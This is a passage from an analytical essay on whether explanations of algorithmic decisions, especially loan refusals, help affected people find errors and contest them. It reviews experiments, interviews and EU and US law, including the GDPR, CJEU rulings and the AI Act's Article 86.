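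The same discrepancy affects the conclusion that counterfactuals had no denunciatory power. The share of the counterfactual group who wished to contest the decision rose from 20% to 37% when the rule was sexist. The paper gives p = 0.3 for this rise, but comparing the shares gives about 0.008. By that calculation, the counterfactual group reacted to the sexist rule about as much as the group with the points table, though far fewer of its members wished to contest when the rule was not sexist.

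Participants can't have learned about the rule from the counterfactuals, because these were identical in both halves of the experiment. John-Mathews produced counterfactuals only for the amount and length of the loan, because an applicant can change those. A counterfactual about sex would have exposed the rule, so the experiment tests only advice on recourse and provides little evidence about counterfactuals in general.

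Participants could have learned about the sexist rule from the list of inputs, which included sex in every sexist case. Measuring how much criticism the list alone provoked requires results from the group that got no explanation and faced no sexist rule, which the paper omits. That group's rate of critical comments can be roughly reconstructed. John-Mathews reports that 46% of all 800 participants made a critical comment, which is about 368 people. The seven reported groups account for 317 of them, which leaves about 51 of the 100 people in the missing group, give or take four for rounding. Without an explanation, the sexist rule therefore raised the share of people who made critical comments only from about 51% to 55%, so the points table and the Shapley values probably did help people notice the rule.

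In the preprint's appendix, the points table for the sexist case gives the applicant 44, 9, 35, 41, 37, 44 and 33 points, which sum to 243. The bank lends above 210, so it should have approved her. The appendix gives her total as 201, which is the correct sum for the version that doesn't use sex as a factor. Nobody could score below 211 on the sexist table as printed, so the bank would never refuse anyone. Participants may have seen a different table. If they saw this one, anyone who added up the points had a good reason, unrelated to sexism, to contest the decision.

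Finally, nobody in the experiment lost a loan. Saying that you want to contest a decision takes far less effort than appealing it, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many people would appeal. The men who faced the sexist rule also had to imagine that they were women.

### Who objected to the sexist rule

John-Mathews then set the counterfactuals aside and compared different kinds of participants who had seen the points table or Shapley values.

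| Wished to contest | Sexist rule | No sexist rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| Men | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| With higher education | 78% | 47% | 31 |
| Without higher education | 36% | 32% | 4 |

Women and men were almost equally keen to contest the sexist refusal. The difference in their reactions comes from the ordinary refusal, which women were more willing to accept. This counts against John-Mathews's suggestion that women reacted more because they are more sensitive to sexism. The difference may also be due to chance, since a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

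The difference by education is much harder to attribute to chance. People without higher education were also more likely to object to the algorithm as a whole, for example by saying that a bank should be more humane. Such objections made up 43% of their critical comments, compared with 17% among people with higher education, whose other critical comments disputed how the algorithm had treated particular facts. An objection to a rule about sex has to dispute the treatment of a particular fact. An explanation can therefore reveal an injustice to only some of the people it affects.

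John-Mathews suggests two solutions. Regulators could define what a good explanation is and have experts examine systems, regardless of what users think. Or firms could test for denunciatory power by deliberately introducing an injustice and checking whether many different kinds of people object to it. The second method would work only if someone made firms use it, because the explanations that do well on this test lead to complaints.

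### Whether the style of explanation changes how fair a refusal seems

In the sexist case, the four groups' average ratings of the decision's fairness ranged only from about 3.3 to 3.5, while the share of participants who wanted to contest it ranged from 37% to 66%. Perceived fairness is the usual measure in experiments on decision subjects, but a researcher who had measured only that here would have missed most of the explanations' effects.

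Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote short stories about people who had received bad news from an algorithm, such as a refused loan, a higher car insurance premium or a frozen bank account. They compared four styles of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, a description of a similar past customer, and statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

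The researchers first asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 cases each. They then gave 12 cases to 325 people online, each of whom saw either one style of explanation or none. The style generally made no significant difference to how just the decisions seemed, except on whether a loan process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate. Style did make a difference in a third study, in which 65 people read about one person whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. The explanation that cited a similar customer did worst, most consistently in comparison with the counterfactual style. Someone refused by a single bank would not be able to compare styles in this way.

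Comments from the 19 interviews suggest why explanations that cited a similar customer were unpopular. Participants objected that one person's failure is weak evidence of another's. But the models behind such decisions do judge people by what happened to others like them, so the least popular style was arguably one of the most honest descriptions of the method. The counterfactual style drew attention to what the applicant could do next. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the bank had said what would have changed its answer: "reject him, but give him alternatives". Drawing attention to next steps may be how the counterfactuals in John-Mathews's experiment discouraged people from contesting, although neither study tested this.

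Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model, and the people in the stories could not appeal. They warn that a style of explanation might raise people's sense of justice artificially by exploiting their biases. The participants' ratings can't rule this out, because the study did not compare decisions known to be right with decisions known to be wrong.

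### Whether a right to appeal has to be usable to seem fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated the effects of three things a bank might add to a refusal. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application an algorithm had rejected. The story had 24 versions, which varied as follows.

- **Explanation.** Kim either got none or learned the weight of each input and what would have changed the result.
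- **Human oversight.** Either the system decided alone, or a bank employee checked cases in which it had low confidence.
- **Appeal.** Kim had no appeal, could object and send more information to the same decision-maker, or could have a new person decide afresh on the information already supplied.
- **Stakes.** Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.

Participants rated how well the bank had informed Kim (informational fairness) and how fair its process was (procedural fairness), from −3 to 3. The explanation raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for about 22% of the variation in them that the other factors did not explain. Either kind of appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, with a corresponding figure of 14%. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 7 to 1. Procedural fairness predicted ratings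 of overall fairness better than informational fairness did.

Yurrita and colleagues expected the effect of an appeal to depend on whether Kim had an explanation, but the evidence was about 13 to 1 against this. Kim can object without knowing the bank's reasons, as Leofante and colleagues point out, but would have much more to say after reading them. Even so, an appeal improved the ratings just as much when Kim had no explanation. Participants also didn't know how often the bank's reviewers changed their minds, so they were rating the existence of an appeal and couldn't judge whether it worked.

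Answers to the more specific questions reflected some of this. The appeal had by far its largest effect on ratings of whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which comes close to asking whether there was an appeal. Average ratings of whether Kim had a voice or could influence the outcome were below zero in every case.

| | No appeal | Objection to the same decision-maker | New decision by another person |
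|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

A bank that reported only the overall rise in procedural fairness would hide that people still thought Kim had little say. In answers to open questions, many participants said they wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with a human.

People tend to call a decision fair when it favours them. To limit this bias, the researchers made the story about Kim rather than the participants. They acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently to being refused themselves.

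### What happens when people can change the result

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested decisions with small but real stakes. They brought 71 people to a laboratory in 23 groups and used Spliddit, a website that divides goods by algorithm, to share out snacks such as crisps and chocolate. Each person first gave the items points according to how much they wanted them, and later took home their share.

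The participants rated the fairness of the result three times, first after seeing who got what, then after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's points, and finally after a chance to change the allocation as a group. The averages below combine the paper's separate figures for participants who were satisfied at the start and those who were dissatisfied.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After the allocation | After the explanation | After a chance to change it |
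|---|---|---|---|
| Own share is fair | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Result for the group is fair | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation made little difference on average. After it, ratings fell from 6.50 to 5.89 among people who had been satisfied with their own share and rose from 3.56 to 4.04 among the others. Some of this change would be expected even without an explanation, because people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time. Every group also went through the three stages in the same order, so the design can't separate the effect of control from the effects of time and conversation.

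The interviews are more informative than the averages because they show that the explanation served both accountability and acceptance. Thirty people thought worse of the result after the explanation showed them how unevenly the algorithm had shared out the points. Some people who got their favourite item had assumed that everyone else did too. But the explanation also led twelve people to decide that any bad result was the fault of whoever had entered the points. One of them said, "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault."

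The numbers even discouraged people from using the control they had. In one group, a participant offered an item to someone who wanted it more, and both were happy with the swap. A third person pointed out how far it would lower the giver's score, the recipient grew uncomfortable, and the group left the allocation unchanged. Seven people found it hard to say they were dissatisfied because their own points suggested they should be satisfied.

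Only 5 of the 23 groups (22%) changed the allocation, yet every group considered it fair once it had had the chance to change it. This acceptance may have been justified. The groups really could change the result, and 17 people said they had looked for a better division and come to think there might not be one. However, Lee and colleagues warn that an interactive display can also make a problem look harder than it is, and so make an algorithm seem fairer than it is. They also warn that operators who learn that openness upsets the people who get least might respond by showing those people less instead of treating them better.

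### Why a rise in perceived fairness is ambiguous

A rise in perceived fairness is as hard to interpret as a rise in trust. If applicants start to rate a bank's refusals as fairer, the bank may have begun to correct its mistakes, or it may be describing them more soothingly.

The worse notice can even get the higher average rating. For example, a bank might be right in 95% of its refusals. An informative notice might raise the rating by 1 point among rightly refused applicants, because they can see that their records are accurate, and lower it by 2 points among those wrongly refused, because they can see the mistake. The average would then rise by 0.85 points. A soothing notice that raised everyone's rating by 1 point would produce a larger average increase, even though it would leave the wrongly refused applicants happier with a decision they ought to challenge.

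So perceived fairness can distinguish the two notices only if the researcher knows which decisions were wrong and analyses the people who received them separately. Yurrita and colleagues recognise this problem and call for future work on "appropriate fairness perceptions", which are high when a system really is fair. They also explain that the field studies perceptions because seeing a fair system as unfair could stop people from accepting it. That is a reasonable concern about fair systems, but an organisation whose system is unfair can use a questionnaire on perceived fairness just as well.

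### Errors found and appeals won

Very few experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, measure whether explanations help decision subjects find real errors or win appeals. The standard outcome is still perceived fairness. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measured it while varying who makes the decision, and researchers are still developing better ways to ask about it, as in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) criticises most studies for testing explanations in isolation rather than together with the right to contest.

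*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes a fairly close case, an experiment with people who report illegal content to online platforms. They were reporting someone else's content and had not received a decision themselves. One form of AI assistance, called Evaluative AI, helped them make more accurate judgements and cope better when the AI was wrong, but it did not reliably improve the written reasons they gave for their reports. Noticing that something is wrong and making a good case about it seem to be separate skills, and an appeal may need both.

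*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analyses 27 real appeals from an e-commerce company, of which 19 succeeded. The successful appeals involved 4.9 investigative steps on average, compared with 2.0 for the rest, and about 16 recorded facts compared with 12. Appeals seem to succeed when someone finds evidence, but reviewers may also investigate further once they suspect a mistake. Nobody assigned the appellants different explanations to see which ones helped.

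The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask people to apply for a small payment using true details about themselves, and choose who gets it by a simple published rule. They could then alter one entry in some of the records so that some applicants who qualify are refused. Refused applicants would receive either a reassuring notice, a counterfactual explanation or a copy of their record, and all of them could appeal. The researchers would count how many wrongly refused applicants in each group appealed and won, and how many rightly refused applicants appealed unsuccessfully. Afterwards, they would have to tell the wrongly refused applicants about the error and pay them.

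## Interviews and surveys: what affected people want and what organisations build

Researchers can also ask people what they want from an explanation and ask organisations why they give one. The answers show what each side thinks explanations are for. They are weaker evidence of what explanations do, because people can misjudge how they would react to a real decision and organisations have reasons to present their motives favourably.

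### An explanation can start an appeal or prevent one

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the researchers worked for Google or the market research firm Ipsos. In each three-hour session, 12 people heard a talk about AI, then discussed imaginary uses of it, such as diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants and scoring credit. They typically compared a system that was right 95% of the time but gave no reasons with one that gave reasons but was right 75% of the time.

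Some participants wanted explanations so they could challenge a decision or expose discrimination, and some wanted to know how to do better next time. Others saw an explanation as a mark of respect, or as something that would help them trust the system. Two Americans disagreed slightly about how explanations relate to appeals. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The other replied that after reading the explanation "you might realize that there is no reason for you to appeal".

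The second American may not have been asking for reassurance, since people can drop an appeal for good reasons as well as bad ones. The workshops can't distinguish good reasons from bad because no participant received a decision. An explanation also may not help people who want one in order to appeal. In John-Mathews's experiment, people who read counterfactuals were less inclined to contest even a sexist refusal.

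Many participants imagined being among the 5% whom the more accurate system got wrong. One German worried that if every employer used the same system, a thousand applications would all get the same answer. An American preferred the system that was right only 75% of the time, because people would trust it less and might not use its output as evidence. This worry is sensible, because greater accuracy can make the remaining mistakes harder to overturn.

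Participants also wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, which neither contesting nor recourse covers. A person negotiates when she asks a decision-maker, such as a bank, to go beyond its rules, for example because her child's accident has left her with huge medical bills. She may agree that the bank has her record right and applied its rule correctly, but she needs somebody with the authority to make an exception.

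The workshops can't show how common any of these views are. Woodruff and colleagues report no votes, deliberately exaggerated some of the trade-offs, and introduced explanation and appeal as options before asking people what they valued.

Experts also expect explanations both to enable challenges and to discourage them. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 specialists in AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. Each specialist sorted 40 cards that named ways to explain or contest decisions. They then discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the perspectives of the agency and of a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged.

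The experts broadly agreed that explaining and contesting serve the same goals, including giving citizens more power. But one hoped that explanations would stop people from contesting acceptable decisions just to cause delay. Another predicted that institutions doing things properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation".

Both could be right. An agency that gets many challenges may be making many mistakes. Schmude and colleagues recommend involving the public early in the design of such systems, partly to avoid "excessive contestation", but they don't say how an agency would tell excessive challenges from justified ones.

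### Winning an appeal without understanding the refusal

In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight ethical principles for AI, including that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that used words such as "appeal" or "redress". Respondents included companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. Many treated an explanation as a necessary step towards contesting a decision, though few said what it should contain.

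For the review itself, most respondents wanted the options people already have when a human makes the decision, such as an internal review, an ombudsman or a court. Several insisted on a human reviewer. National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a contested decision may introduce bias and produce results that nobody can reproduce. This is a fair point, but the bank's own decisions would be among those people could contest. Consultation responses describe what respondents want a government to adopt, so they don't show how a respondent treats its own customers. The responses also leave out many of the people whom algorithms are most likely to harm, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge.

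*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 29 people near Chennai in India and 15 near Boston in the United States about applying for land or affordable housing. The interviewees included applicants, officials, lawyers, and staff of organisations that help applicants. Humans made the decisions in both places, but the researchers wanted to learn from these cases because agencies are developing algorithms for similar decisions.

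One Boston applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed and won after the housing authority denied her priority. Asked whether she now knew the reason, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. So an explanation may well have been necessary, but the applicant didn't have to understand it herself.

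Other obstacles had little to do with explanations. The Boston housing authorities generally gave people ten days to answer a letter. One woman followed up on her application for about a decade, then found that her name was no longer on the list. Staff told her to reapply. Near Chennai, officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application, so coordinators from a local charity kept copies and asked officials to sign and date them at each follow-up meeting.

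Even people who understood the reason for a decision could argue badly against it. A Boston lawyer described tenants who faced losing their housing assistance and only apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The lawyer would instead tell the housing authority that a tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and offer a new assessment and a review of her medication, which the authority could accept as a reason to expect better behaviour. The tenant wouldn't have learned to make this argument from a clear statement of why the authority wanted to end her assistance.

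People also had reasons to stay silent. The woman who won her appeal said she wouldn't appeal again because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody. Residents of one village near Chennai said a council leader had pushed them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election.

Karusala and colleagues recruited many of their participants through helpers, so they probably heard more than usual about the value of helpers. In India, a charity worker also translated some of the conversations, and the researchers took notes instead of recording. Still, the case for giving information to helpers doesn't depend on how many applicants have a helper. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) took up a similar idea in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, designing an interface to help social counsellors understand and challenge the results of a welfare-fraud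 system.

### Contesting alone and contesting together

People who contest a decision alone usually want a different outcome for themselves, but those who contest together may want to change the system that made all their decisions, which requires different information. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of men and 36% of women with similar records. It could give every refused woman a complete and accurate account of her own case without revealing the gap. Someone would have to pool the decisions on about 500 men and 500 women before a gap of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.04).

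The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed thought collective challenges were better at changing systems than individual ones. One said that people contest a decision to protect their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". The researchers also distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of why an institution is entitled to use it. With a descriptive explanation, a claimant can find out that a welfare agency's algorithm counted her income twice and correct her file. A group that thinks the agency shouldn't score claimants for fraud at all needs the agency's reasons for doing so.

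People can bring collective challenges in court or outside it. Some respondents to the Australian consultation favoured class actions, in which many people sue together, because they cost each person less and because AI often affects people as members of a group. Several wanted lawyers, governments or other groups to be able to contest on someone's behalf. A forum run by the accounting firm KPMG wrote that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims" and wanted organisations to look for harm themselves.

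Near Chennai, a group of women whose husbands had disappeared needed a card that entitles widows to benefits. The district's chief official had repeatedly refused them because they had no death certificates, so they went to him together and demanded the cards. The charity's lawyer said that the protest drew press attention and that the official provided the cards straight away. No one had made a factual mistake about the women, and even a full explanation of the rule would only have confirmed the refusals. They won an exception without a lawsuit, though Karusala and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would become policy. In Boston, legal groups did change a rule by persuading housing authorities to look less far back into applicants' criminal records.

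British students protested together in 2020 against an algorithm that had determined their exam grades. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) quotes one of their signs: "Your algorithm does not know me." The complaint is about being graded by an algorithm at all, so checking each student's data for errors wouldn't have resolved it.

The 14 experts knew much more about lawsuits than about alternatives such as mediation, perhaps because Schmude and colleagues found them partly through their own professional networks. None of the experts spoke as a claimant outside the role-play.

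### Who sees the explanations that organisations build

The people who build AI systems mostly explain them to each other. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists at technology and financial firms that didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used these tools. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry.

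Engineers were the most common readers of explanations, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five served engineers, three served advice users and none served decision subjects. The paper's main finding is that explanations rarely reach "end users". Its definition of that term is broad enough to include a loan officer, but its examples of end users who did not receive explanations include loan applicants and drivers.

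One organisation used Shapley values to explain credit models for financial institutions, and could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An applicant who read that could question her bank about its use of age. Bhatt and colleagues write that customer support staff can use this information to answer applicants, but that end users don't yet see the explanations, so it is unclear how much any applicant learned.

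An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced people like them. It used a method that finds the past customers who most influenced a prediction, but the method was too slow and kept picking the same few drivers, who were unlike any others.

Interviewees gave other reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some worried that explanations could reveal private data or let outsiders reconstruct the model. Many organisations also judged explanations by whether experts agreed with them, and some had experts check them before users could see them. This can stop nonsense from reaching users, but a faithful explanation of a faulty model may also look like nonsense. An organisation that shows applicants only the explanations its experts find sensible may therefore withhold the ones applicants most need. Herman's worry about explanations that drift towards people's expectations also applies here.

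Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals*, which summarises the same interviews, concludes that explanation techniques must improve before they can serve people outside the organisation. That is probably true of the insurer's method, but a bank does not need a new technique to show an applicant the record it used. The interviews covered explanation methods, so some of these organisations may have shared records in other ways.

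Members of the Partnership on AI are probably keener on openness than most firms, so the typical firm may have explained even less. The interviews also took place before 2020, and language models can now turn a model's output into readable prose for each applicant at little cost. This makes it easier to send out explanations, but not to ensure that they accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

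### Why organisations explain

The interviewees gave Bhatt and colleagues several reasons for wanting explanations.

| Reason | What it involved | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Finding out why a model does badly on certain cases | Engineers |
| Monitoring | Seeing how changes in incoming data affect results | Engineers |
| Audit | Showing that a financial model is sound | Internal risk and legal staff |
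| Regulation and complaints | Giving reasons for an underwriting decision or answering a complaint | Customers |
| Company principles | Meeting a commitment to explainable AI | Executives |

Debugging a model can greatly help the people it is used to make decisions about, since a bank that fixes its model may stop refusing people wrongly. But it does nothing for an applicant the bank has already refused. Answering complaints could serve either accountability or acceptance. Support staff might use an explanation to find out whether a customer is right, or to get her to drop the complaint.

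Interviews can't settle whether an organisation explains its systems to be held accountable or to win acceptance. A company that uses explanations to calm people down has little reason to tell a researcher, and an engineer may not know why the legal department asked for them. Interviewees are more believable when they admit something that makes their organisation look worse, as some did when they conceded that explainability had become a box to tick.

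*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the Australian government's AI ethics principles. Transparency and explainability came up in 18 interviews and contestability in 8. Some interviewees wanted explanations so that they could answer to clients when a prediction was wrong, and others so that users would trust the system. One team had chosen a slightly less accurate model because its predictions were easier to explain.

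When these builders did discuss contesting, they often did not mean an appeal by the person affected. In one medical project, it meant doctors could send a patient for further review even if the system had rated the patient low-risk. Another interviewee said that people are reluctant to trust a system that doesn't let them disagree with it. On this view, letting people object is a way to win their acceptance. The counts call for some caution because interviewees began with the three or four principles most relevant to their work, and some worked on systems, such as drones or climate models, that make no decisions about individuals.

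Builders' accounts of their own efforts may also be too generous. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) asked 10 practitioners and 20 users about the recommendations on Chinese platforms that sell meals, travel and entertainment. The practitioners described measures they had taken to protect privacy and deserve trust, but the users considered these measures insufficient.

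Bhatt and colleagues advise organisations to ask people what they would need to "understand, trust, or contest" a prediction. It would be better to ask about trusting and contesting separately. If a bank combines them in one question, it can send applicants a friendly summary that doesn't help them contest the prediction, and still report that it gave them what they asked for.

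## Legal texts: what must be disclosed and what may be done with it

Most of the organisations that described their explanation tools to researchers kept the results to themselves, though the law often requires them to tell people more. Older laws on personal data and credit let a refused loan applicant see her record and have mistakes in it corrected. Newer rules on AI require much of the information to go to the organisations that buy the systems. The EU's data protection law comes closest to giving the applicant the reasons for the refusal, her record and a review of the decision, but its full protections apply only if software made the decision without real human involvement.

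| Law | Who receives the information | Does it concern her own decision? | Can she check it? | Does review or correction go with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | The person | Yes, if software alone decided | Her data, yes; the reasoning, mostly through a regulator or court | Correction of data, human review and a right to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The person, on request | Yes | It provides no means | No, only a separate complaint to a regulator |
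| AI Act, instructions for use (EU) | The organisation using the system | No | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Platform workers | Yes | Partly, by questioning a contact person | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The applicant | Yes | Only against what she already knows | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | The applicant | Partly | Yes, against her credit file | Correction of the file, but no new decision |
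| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | The consumer | Yes | Partly | Correction of data and an appeal |

### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank, for example, may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

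Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It usually has to do this around the time it obtains their data, before it has decided anything about them, so the information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 lets a person request the same information later, such as after a refusal. She can also get a copy of her personal data, normally within a month and free of charge.

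The right to a copy applies even if a loan officer made the decision. The applicant whose record at the bank includes somebody else's missed payments would see the error and could have it corrected under Article 16. However, Article 22 doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider a loan officer's refusal.

Even where Article 22 applies, it sets no deadline for a review and no test for when a challenge should succeed. This is the fourth of Stewart's five failures, a forum without standards. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the right to contest is central to the article yet "barely articulated", a phrase they take from two legal scholars.

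### When a credit score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of who makes the lending decision. After a bank refused her a loan, a German woman asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

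The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to her, and the bank wouldn't have known how to.

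Even after the ruling, if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither does the firm duty to explain the logic. But an officer who considers the system's advice may still follow it when it is wrong, as participants in many experiments did. The applicant therefore has a weaker right to an explanation, even though the system may have influenced the result nearly as much as if the officer had simply accepted the score.

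### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the word appears only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. The CJEU settled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case arose after a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a bad risk.

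CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since losing. She also had good reason to doubt what she had been told, because the score she received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

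A Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the disclosed information.

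The CJEU required less than this, but more than the agency had supplied. It held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view of it and contest it. So the explanation must be short and easy to understand, describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and show the person which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

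This reasoning makes disclosure for accountability a legal requirement. The purpose of the disclosure determines what it must contain, so a company can't defend a vague notice by showing that its customers found it reassuring. But the CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can be true without revealing the error in a decision.

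The CJEU also pointed out that the right to check one's data comes from a different part of Article 15, so CK can demand the data as well as the explanation, and would be wise to ask for both. The rule that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation protects her from a disclosure she couldn't use. It does less for an expert acting on her behalf, who might have found the formula more useful than a summary.

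The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but CK can't easily tell whether it is. The Vienna court had worried that a company could supply false information, and had asked whether she must receive enough to verify it. The CJEU said the agency would have to explain how the actual assessment came to differ from the result it had sent her, but didn't give her a general right to the other customers' scores. If the agency claims that the material is protected, it must show it to a regulator or court. That gives her a forum, though a slow one, since the judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling she was trying to enforce.

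Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more generously. They argue that a person's right to express her point of view should let her submit facts the model ignored, and that a right to an explanation could include testing alternative inputs or learning that equally good models disagree about her. The first claim fits the text well, although a right to submit facts does not oblige anyone to act on them. The judgment gives some support to testing alternative inputs, because a person who can do so gets the information the CJEU thought might be enough. The claim about disagreeing models is poorly supported. It rests largely on a recital about reducing errors, and it would require banks to train models they never use, whereas the CJEU asked for an account of the procedure the agency had actually applied.

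### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems largely as products. The information it requires goes mainly from providers, who make the systems, to deployers, who use them. Providers of high-risk systems have to supply instructions that cover things such as the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight. A bank could use these instructions to decide whether to rely on the system, but they contain nothing about any particular applicant, and applicants have no right to see them. Deployers also have to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

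Article 86 is the exception. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III, a list that includes credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

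Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output, so it would help the applicant whose loan officer took the system's advice. But a bank might satisfy it by writing, "Our system estimated your risk of default, an officer considered the estimate, and your payment history was the main reason." She would still need her GDPR copy of the record to discover the two missed payments. Article 86 also doesn't entitle her to a review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this restriction may limit the right's practical impact.

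Since 2016, French law has required public bodies to disclose, on request, how they used an algorithm in a decision about someone. They must state how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where the data came from, which operations it carried out, and the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to that person's case. The duty covers algorithms that only assist an official, but there are exclusions for matters such as national security.

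The European consumer organisation BEUC wants regulators to interpret Article 86 in the light of the Austrian case. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should enable people to spot a breach of the law and use their right under Article 85 to complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons whenever they refuse an explanation.

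BEUC points out that the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful", and that the CJEU defined the GDPR right to an explanation by its purpose. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because the CJEU derived the content of that explanation from the right to contest the decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act carries no such right. Article 85 lets people complain to a regulator about breaches of the act, but a bank can comply with the act and still wrongly refuse an applicant, in which case the regulator might have nothing to correct.

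### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed much of it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties of their providers and deployers apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Similar rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

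The amendment didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. Formally, then, people have had this right since August 2026.

In practice it may not cover anything yet. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules begin, the act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from then on. Operators include deployers, so the exemption, read literally, covers practically every Annex III system that a bank or employer could be using in December 2026. A court might read it more narrowly, since the recital that explains it is mostly about sparing providers new requirements for existing products. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

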